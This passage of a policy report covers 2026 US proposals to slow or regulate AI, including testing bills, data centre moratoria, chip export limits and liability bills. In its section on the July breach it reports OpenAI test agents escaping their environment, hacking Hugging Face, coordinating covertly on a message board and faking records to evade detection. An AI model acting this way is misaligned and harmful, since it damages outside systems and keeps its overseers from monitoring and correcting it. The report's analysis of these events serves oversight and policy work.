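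Government testers may also struggle to keep up. S. 2938 authorises no money for testing, although Kumar and Manning expect many more models to exceed its threshold by the end of 2028. It is also becoming harder to understand why models do what they do, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

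Private testers could take on some of the work, but Gottheimer said at a Washington event in November that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. Those limits are a reason to give government testers a proper budget, but they don't show that voluntary testing would work better, since the same officials would do it.

Under S. 2938, a shortage of testers need not delay a release, because the developer doesn't have to wait for results. But people could assume the government had checked a model when it had barely looked at it. The House bill's deadline has the same weakness, because an overworked agency could run out of time and let dangerous models through.

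Secrecy makes this harder to detect. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led a letter calling on the government to explain how its voluntary reviews work, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. The government could keep the details of dangerous tests secret and still publish which models it had tested and for how long.

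A more basic problem is that a model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, or it can attack outside computers during testing. MIRI's article supports S. 2938 but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

The bill may go a little further than the article suggests. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run", and all covered developers must answer the department's requests, whether or not they plan an early release. The department could therefore argue that it may ask about a model still in training. But developers don't have to tell the department when training starts, so officials might not know whom to ask. A developer could also argue that the law doesn't apply yet, because the bill covers a system that "was trained" with more than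 10²⁶ operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that number. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that requires notice before a large training run.

Reason objected to the whole idea, arguing that developers would spend time and money on compliance that they could use to keep America ahead. Sharing materials under S. 2938 would cost money, but a company training a model of this size can afford to copy files and answer questions. Delay is the bigger problem, and a fixed deadline like the one in the House bill would limit it. If testing only informs Congress, as Hawley and Blumenthal intended, it is worth a delay of a few weeks. Testing before release would be a poor substitute for a pause if training itself turned out to be dangerous.

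### The September 2026 push for a vote

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), lists no action since. Nearly a year later, in mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. In the letter, quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that "swarms" of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems had removed any lingering doubt about the danger.

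The timing helped the bill's supporters, because current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. But Congress was about to leave for the election campaign, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. Even if the Senate had passed the bill at once, the House would not have taken it up until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

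Hawley was soon promoting legal liability as well. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he wanted to make companies pay for the damage their AI agents caused. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, his proposal would also let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. His position was similar in 2023, when he preferred lawsuits to a regulator. Testing and liability can work together, since a test report showing a danger would be powerful evidence against a company that released the model anyway.

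Warner's bill had even less time. It began with no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. If neither bill becomes law by January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Blumenthal and Warner will then be in the majority, but overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican votes if every senator votes.

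## Slowing AI by limiting data centres and chips

Some legislators have tried to limit the data centres and chips that AI depends on, because these are easier to control than training, which a company can do without anyone's permission. A company can't build a large data centre in secret, since the site needs land, permits and usually a power connection. When Texas audited its planned data centres in 2026, the state's grid operator already had a list of them, and 93 per cent of the 465 projects it questioned had replied by November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Officials can also control the sale of advanced chips, because exporters need a licence to ship them to China.

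### Senator Sanders's construction moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed new laws on AI. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, and its text names no other sponsor. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

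The bill covers a site under one owner or operator if either of these is true:

- The site develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.
- The site can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

The second test depends on equipment, so it would also cover a large supercomputer used only to forecast the weather. The bill's 20-megawatt threshold is low for a new AI site. Six buildings at a campus in Abilene, Texas, have about 618 megawatts between them, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Kern (2026) cites in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*. Each building averages about five times the threshold.

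Builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites as well as new ones. Existing data centres could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. Since the bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, owners probably could not replace old racks with faster ones.

The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to meet the conditions in the table and expressly declare it over.

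| Concern | What new laws would have to ensure | How a building halt would help |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | Federal approval of AI products before release | Indirectly, by limiting the computing power for new models |
| Jobs and wealth | Policies to prevent job losses; a share of the wealth for the public | Indirectly, by slowing the spread of AI |
| Electricity and environment | No increase in consumers' bills; no harm to the climate or environment | Directly |
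| Local consent and working conditions | Communities can reject a site; no subsidies; union jobs | Directly |

If this bill became law, 41 senators could use the filibuster to block its repeal, so the filibuster would protect the pause instead of the developers. A later Congress with enough votes could still repeal the law without meeting any of the conditions, so the list is mainly a statement of what Sanders wants in return for ending the pause.

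Safety is only one of his reasons. The bill's findings open with ten warnings about AI, six of them wholly or partly about jobs. Only one, from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, gives a probability that AI will wipe out humanity (10 to 20 per cent). The findings then quote the 2023 pause letter and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would support a slowdown if other countries slowed down too.

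These aims are poorly matched, since a data centre could create union jobs, pay for its own electricity and still train a dangerous model. The bill would require quarterly reports on water use, noise and wages, but not on how many chips a site has or what it trains with them. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and withhold future permits, but the bill sets no fine for building illegally. In September, Sanders proposed a more direct ban on training advanced models.

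The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those in the table. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, says the purpose is to promote global coordination on AI safety. But a country would also need policies to prevent job losses and a right for communities to reject data centres, and it is hard to think of one that has all of this. The ban would therefore apply to American allies as well as China. With upgrades and new construction halted at home, American chip companies would have almost no customers for AI chips.

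### The Texas pause

Texas did pause data centres in 2026, although for reasons other than the danger of AI. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped reviewing large new users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt their permits.

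National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that the freeze had ended only for environmental permits, on 16 November, and that by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. Some reports in November had announced that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

Abbott acted through state agencies and needed no new law, so he could start the pause quickly and end part of it just as quickly. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him in November, has promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass stricter rules. She takes office on 19 January.

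Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that the environmental agency had cleared some construction permits despite Abbott's order, according to Scripps News. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. Kern reports that developers that had both a customer and their own power supply kept building. Kern also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two Abilene buildings started up around 1 November, though their operator, Oracle, had not confirmed this.

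It is hard to tell how much construction Texas prevented. In August ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the most electricity Texans have ever used at once. In September it excluded 373 projects, with about 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first review, and gave the highest priority to 204 projects with about 66 gigawatts. The chair of the utility commission had already said that much of the demand would never arrive, so some of the excluded projects may never have been built anyway, and stopping those would not slow AI.

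### What voters decided in November 2026

Local voters have gone further than most legislators. In April, two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure giving themselves a say over large tax-funded development districts, which cities also use for data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls the vote the first of its kind.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The table groups the measures by what voters were asked.

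| Question | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some, such as the largest | 12 | Approved |
| Stop development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Set other limits, such as zoning or a public vote on large projects | 5 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Open particular land to data centres | 5 | Rejected |
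| Uphold a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only the last result, in Harwood, North Dakota, favoured the industry. Twenty measures imposed a ban or a moratorium, and nine had no legal force. The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is therefore misleading, and its count of at least 33 restrictive results came from early returns. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 restrictive measures, based on a consultancy's research. That count and Ballotpedia's both include 21 measures in Ohio, so they differ over the other states. Ballotpedia's tally is better because it accounts for every measure by type.

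These votes show legislators that data centres are unpopular, but give them very little evidence about whether the public wants slower AI research. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* lists the main issues as electricity demand, the size of the sites and how much say the community has. It also notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval, so some construction will continue in places that voted against it.

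Congress has since tried to address the complaint about electricity bills while making construction easier. The Senate passed a permitting bill by 63 votes to 32 on 19 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 3 December. Federal regulators will require new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources, the Associated Press reported in *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law also shortens environmental reviews and limits courts' power to block projects. It makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits its predecessors granted, which weakens a tool a future president might have used to slow AI. If the law keeps household bills down, supporters of a construction moratorium will lose one of their most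 popular arguments.

### Chip exports and the defence bill

A US ban on building data centres would not apply in China, but Congress can slow Chinese developers by restricting sales of the American chips they want. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the rules on these sales, agreeing to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

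Three bills would tighten the rules, as Eastland explains in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would stop sales to China and other "countries of concern" of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200. It would also try to prevent Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in other countries.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or keeping an inventory of them.
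- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

The first bill has changed considerably. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January to approve the bill as its House sponsors introduced it. That bill would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president could veto such a resolution, but would need Congress to remove a ban written into law. Two accounts of the revised bill from early December differ on how long its ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, while Eastland describes one of at least 18 months. Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

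Supporters chose to put all three measures in the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill. This time leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says he expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because Trump wants the funding. As of early December, both chambers still had to pass the final bill, so the restrictions were not law.

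### The Nvidia hearings

A scandal at Nvidia had helped the bills' supporters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and was under investigation for smuggling them to China. American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to.

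Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Scott's committee held a public hearing on 3 December. Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

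Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, asked Huang why he now agreed that American companies should get the best chips first, after Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to that effect. Huang said he did not know the bill's details. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

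The pressure had some effect before Congress passed anything. Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for locating chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

None of this was meant to slow AI development in the United States. Scott opened the hearing by calling AI a global race that the country must not lose, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, wanted to rein in AI development, but she treated chip exports as a separate issue on which people could agree whatever they thought of regulation. Export limits could even speed up the research that a domestic pause is supposed to slow,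 if the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China go to American developers instead.

### How much these limits would slow AI

A halt on construction would leave a great deal of computing power in use. If each A100, the older Nvidia chip in Heim and Koessler's example, used one kilowatt including its share of the cooling, six buildings with 618 megawatts at the Abilene campus could power about 618,000 of them. At full speed, these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law and in S. 2938, in about six days. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, but newer chips are much faster. One existing campus could therefore train a model above the threshold within weeks.

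Supporters of a moratorium can reply that they are more worried about future models, which may need far more computing power than today's. S. 4214 would make those models harder to train by forbidding upgrades to existing data centres as well as the construction of new ones. Companies could still train larger models by diverting chips that serve paying customers, but they would lose revenue and could do this only until they ran out of chips to divert.

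Better methods would weaken a limit on data centres and chips every year. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, the same chips could do after two years what would once have required four times as many. But without a moratorium, developers would have more chips as well as better methods. Limiting hardware could therefore slow progress considerably without stopping it, and the delay would depend on how much progress comes from chips and how much from methods. Neither Texas's partial pause nor the November ballot measures have lasted long enough for researchers to measure the delay.

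A town's ban may also just send a developer to the next county, and a national ban might send construction abroad. The export provisions in S. 4214 would make a move abroad much harder by denying American chips to almost every other country. But they would be difficult to enforce. Scott cited reports that Chinese developers already use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some of these arrangements, but officials would need to know who was really using the chips.

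Huang argues that a complete ban on sales would encourage China to develop competing chips sooner, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). He has an interest in selling more chips, but his argument is plausible because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from its Chinese rivals. The MATCH Act is partly a response to this risk, because those rivals need advanced machines to make their chips. The evidence that export limits work is incomplete. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Lower official sales show that the limits affect Nvidia, but not how much they have slowed China's AI programmes, especially as nobody knows how many chips smugglers have delivered.

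A construction ban would also favour existing data centre owners. National Law Review reports early signs that sites with power and approvals are becoming more valuable as local limits make new ones harder to build. A national moratorium would probably do the same on a larger scale, protecting the biggest technology companies from new competitors, which is the opposite of what Sanders wants.

Limits on data centres and chips are better suited to slowing AI over several years than to dealing with an emergency. If a company found that a model it had already trained was dangerous, a ban on new data centres would not stop that model from running.

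## Senate inquiries after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share code. (An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own.) The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule that applies only at release would not have stopped them, and neither would a limit on new data centres.

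Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that senators from both parties demanded explanations and that, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, House members unveiled a bill to let officials shut down dangerous systems. The senators relied on letters and invitations, which OpenAI was free to refuse.

### The breach and the disputes about it

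Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI later described the breach as the most severe activity of this kind it had found from its models, and said the models had turned to bad strategies to solve hard tasks.

Two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, examined the incident. METR is a non-profit that works with AI companies to study their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

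Drawing on published reports, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents first got past the barrier between OpenAI's systems and the internet on 26 May (Casar, 2026). OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the company let the tests continue both times. Investigators also found that agents had faked records to avoid detection and that none had alerted a human.

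It is still unclear how far the activity spread. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-sponsored the testing bill S. 2938, cited researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal (2026), the researchers also said that OpenAI seemed to have known about the site by June. Other researchers blamed OpenAI's agents for a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI was investigating that claim.

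Legislators also gave different accounts of how much the outside investigators could see. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI gave them data on only a single week. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could look at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Perhaps someone confused the time the investigators spent with the period they studied. Even on Casar's account, they could not study the agents' use of message boards in May or the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR itself lists as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

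### Letters, deadlines and replies

The first letters came from the House. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, sent Altman a friendly letter on 31 July. Ogles (2026) wanted to work with the industry on securing test environments, and warned that safety restrictions on AI models can also stop defenders from using them to investigate an attack.

On 10 August, Rep. Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs in a letter that his office published. OpenAI replied three weeks later without the logs and referred him to its blog post, a conference talk and the outside investigators' reports. Casar answered that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for publishing the records. He listed nine questions that OpenAI had not answered, including whether it had told any law enforcement agency about the breach and what had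 happened to the data and login details that the agents took.

The senators' letters followed in September.

| Member | Date | Main demands | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar (House) | 2 September | Full answers to his August letter; release of future findings | 15 September |
| Blumenthal | 9 September | A list of every escape by OpenAI's agents and every website they used; any limits on the outside investigation | 24 September |
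| Josh Hawley | 9 September | Answers to 16 questions; records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue agents | 1 October |
| Chris Van Hollen, Maryland Democrat | 10 September | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about the models' risks | Immediately |

Blumenthal asked OpenAI seven precise questions, including how it had failed to notice thousands of covert messages over several weeks and when it had told the safety committee that advises its board. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model it launched on 3 September, was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Blumenthal also asked why the company had released such a model weeks after its agents had evaded its safeguards.

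His footnotes show that Congress had little information of its own. They cite METR, the New York Times, a website set up by the researchers, a thread on the forum Hacker News and two posts on X. Blumenthal argued that the breach showed the need for the compulsory independent audits in S. 2938. He read the bill generously, since it doesn't require notice of internal use.

Hawley went further and opened a formal investigation. He chairs a Senate subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management, which gave him jurisdiction if an AI breach counts as a disaster. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, he accused the company of redacting important details from its account and called it "reckless" for continuing the tests. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* gives the number of questions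 and the October deadline.

His investigation also covered more than the breach. CyberScoop quotes him promising to look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he cited public warnings from AI experts, including researchers at Anthropic.

OpenAI publicly responded to Hawley and Van Hollen by saying it had already investigated. A spokesman, Nate Evans, called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley had just called that report incomplete.

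Later that month, in the week of Blumenthal's deadline, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. This was part of the information Blumenthal had requested, but the disclosure followed a review of the models' activity that OpenAI was carrying out anyway, so it is unclear how much the senators contributed to it.

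### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", one day before his deadline for answers. He had invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said it received the invitation only on the Friday before the hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings don't give the public a record of what the company said, and senators can't compare answers from different meetings as they can with sworn testimony.

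Chris Painter, president of METR, which had seen most of the evidence, testified that agents could now finish tasks that take human experts days. They work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported him.

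Other witnesses wanted more than disclosure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, proposed giving independent researchers the same access as employees while a company is developing a model. He also wanted developers to keep readable logs of their agents' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had left OpenAI partly in protest, suggested that developers might have to put less effort into making AI more capable. He came closest of the witnesses to asking for a slowdown, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

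The day before, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal dismissed the accord because a company could decide that it no longer felt bound, and he urged his colleagues to pass S. 2938. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also thought voluntary promises were not enough, and saw growing agreement that the government needed a say.

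Most of the Republicans were more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Rick Scott of Florida made much the same argument. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, took a middle position and asked the witnesses about laws on sharing information and reporting incidents.

Hawley disagreed with his party. He wanted Congress to hold AI companies responsible for their agents, as makers of other products are for theirs, and predicted that liability would make developers train their models more carefully. He also opposed exempting the companies from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Without an exemption, companies that agree to slow down together by holding back products could be breaking that law.

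The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack computers. It would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is a different bill.)

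Current federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue, according to Dickinson Wright. But if an agent breaks in without its owners' knowledge, it is hard to show that anyone intended the offence.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the new bill would deal with this by creating separate rules for the people who build agents and the people who run them:

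- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block an operator or developer that committed, attempted or conspired to commit a hacking offence. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time".

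The rule for operators would be hard to apply, because recklessness normally means that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, and a court can't easily say that of software. In a Washington Post article quoted by MeriTalk, Hawley wrote that users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way". The bill should use that wording, because it places the fault with the user.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing law could help hold AI companies responsible. State courts have long applied rules about carelessness to new machines, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. He also wanted Congress to let consumers sue when an agent carries out a cyberattack. If an attack causes death or serious injury, he proposed strict liability, which means the company pays even if it took every reasonable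 precaution. Hawley and Murphy's bill is milder because it always requires some fault.

### Applying the bill to the July breach

Nobody could prosecute OpenAI under this bill for the July breach, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Courts also presume that new civil liability covers only future acts unless Congress clearly says otherwise. But the breach is still a useful test of how the bill would work. OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, so either rule could apply. The table uses the rule for developers and assumes that a victim such as Hugging Face could sue.

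| What the victim would have to prove | Evidence from July | How hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered its systems without authorisation | OpenAI has admitted it | Easy |
| OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that the agents could hack | Agents got past its internet barrier in May; security alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Fairly easy |
| OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards | The test environment failed to contain the agents; testing went on after both alerts | Disputed |
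| The missing safeguards led to the loss | OpenAI could have stopped testing after the second alert | Probably not hard |
| The loss was at least $5,000 | The cost of investigating and repairing the systems | Easy |

The case would therefore depend on what counts as "reasonable". OpenAI could argue that it had isolated the agents, that it had systems to detect suspicious activity, and that nobody had dealt with an attack like this before. The victim would reply that detection systems are no safeguard if the company carries on after they raise an alert. Casar's letter also mentions reports that OpenAI had disconnected its monitoring systems during earlier tests, which the company has neither confirmed nor denied. If the reports are true, they would strengthen the victim's case considerably.

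A prosecutor would have a harder task than Hugging Face, since criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. To imprison an executive, the prosecutor would presumably also have to show what the executive knew or should have known. The alerts of June and July might never have reached Altman.

Under current law, a victim could sue for negligence without proving intent. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, and that OpenAI caused its loss by breaking that duty. The bill would make it much easier to show that the duty existed, because Congress would have created it by law.

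### How liability might slow development

A liability law would make rushing more expensive but leave companies to decide whether to wait. Suppose a developer could remove a 10 per cent risk of a breach by delaying its tests for a month, at a cost of $200 million. If money were its only concern, it would wait only if it expected a breach to cost it more than $2 billion. Repairing one company's computers would probably cost far less, so damages for a breach like the one in July might not change the decision.

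The threat of prison could have more effect on executives than damages, because even a rich company cannot serve a sentence for them. Liability for operators might also slow AI, because some businesses, fearing lawsuits, would wait to buy agents until developers could show that the agents are safe.

AI companies will try to pass legal risk on to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can decide whether the provider or the customer ultimately pays, but it can't bind a third party like Hugging Face or remove anyone's criminal liability.

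Courts can also order a company to change what it does, which is the closest a lawsuit comes to imposing a pause. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman personally under existing law. Among other things, he wants the court to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If a judge agreed, a single state's lawsuit would halt a frontier developer's work until an outsider approved its safeguards, without a vote in Congress. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has filed a separate suit under California's computer crime law. OpenAI is fighting that suit and argues that it published its findings, slowed its own development and held back a model that fell short of its standards.

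These lawsuits may be most useful for the evidence they produce. Once a case gets past its early stages, the parties can demand each other's internal documents, and a judge can punish a company that withholds them. Casar asked for the agents' logs and did not get them. A plaintiff could ask a judge to order OpenAI to release them, although OpenAI could try to keep sensitive material out of public view.

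The main weakness of liability is that it takes effect after the harm. A company can compensate Hugging Face for a breach but could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and a developer that expects to be bankrupt either way has no further financial reason to be careful. The fear of falling behind China is a weaker argument against this bill than against a pause, because the bill would let a developer with reasonable safeguards keep working at full speed.

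Hawley's bill is one of several proposals, none of them law, that would let people harmed by AI sue. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced earlier with Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). On 7 October a House Democrat published a draft with a similar purpose (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

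### What Congress could not compel

The inquiries had a few useful results. In its reply to Casar, OpenAI revealed security errors, including a badly isolated test environment. The hearing put Painter's account on the public record, and the letters listed specific questions for OpenAI, so it could not later claim that nobody had asked them. But most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI's reports, the two outside groups and independent researchers, and much of it was public before the senators wrote.

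Their letters had no legal force. Blumenthal, Casar and Van Hollen were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own. Hawley was in a stronger position as a chairman, but OpenAI could still ignore his letter and decline his invitation. Even under a subpoena, Altman could have refused to answer questions that might incriminate him, though a company cannot withhold its records on that ground.

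California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at about the time of the hearing, as part of an inquiry into the breach and other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. Bonta can also sue if he finds that the company broke California law, whereas a Senate committee can only publish what it learns, refer it to prosecutors or write a bill.

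Legislators abroad have less power over an American company. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, according to Dickinson Wright. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents, and under a 1987 law either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison or, for a company, a fine of up to A$25,000. That fine is trivial for OpenAI, and Australia's parliament, unlike the United States Senate, would struggle to enforce a summons against executives in San Francisco.

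Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats who will chair congressional committees from January have promised to investigate AI companies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night that someone would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. The new chairs could use subpoenas to obtain the logs that Casar requested in August, but Congress would still have to pass a new law to make OpenAI stop a test.

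## Bills that would let officials shut down an AI system

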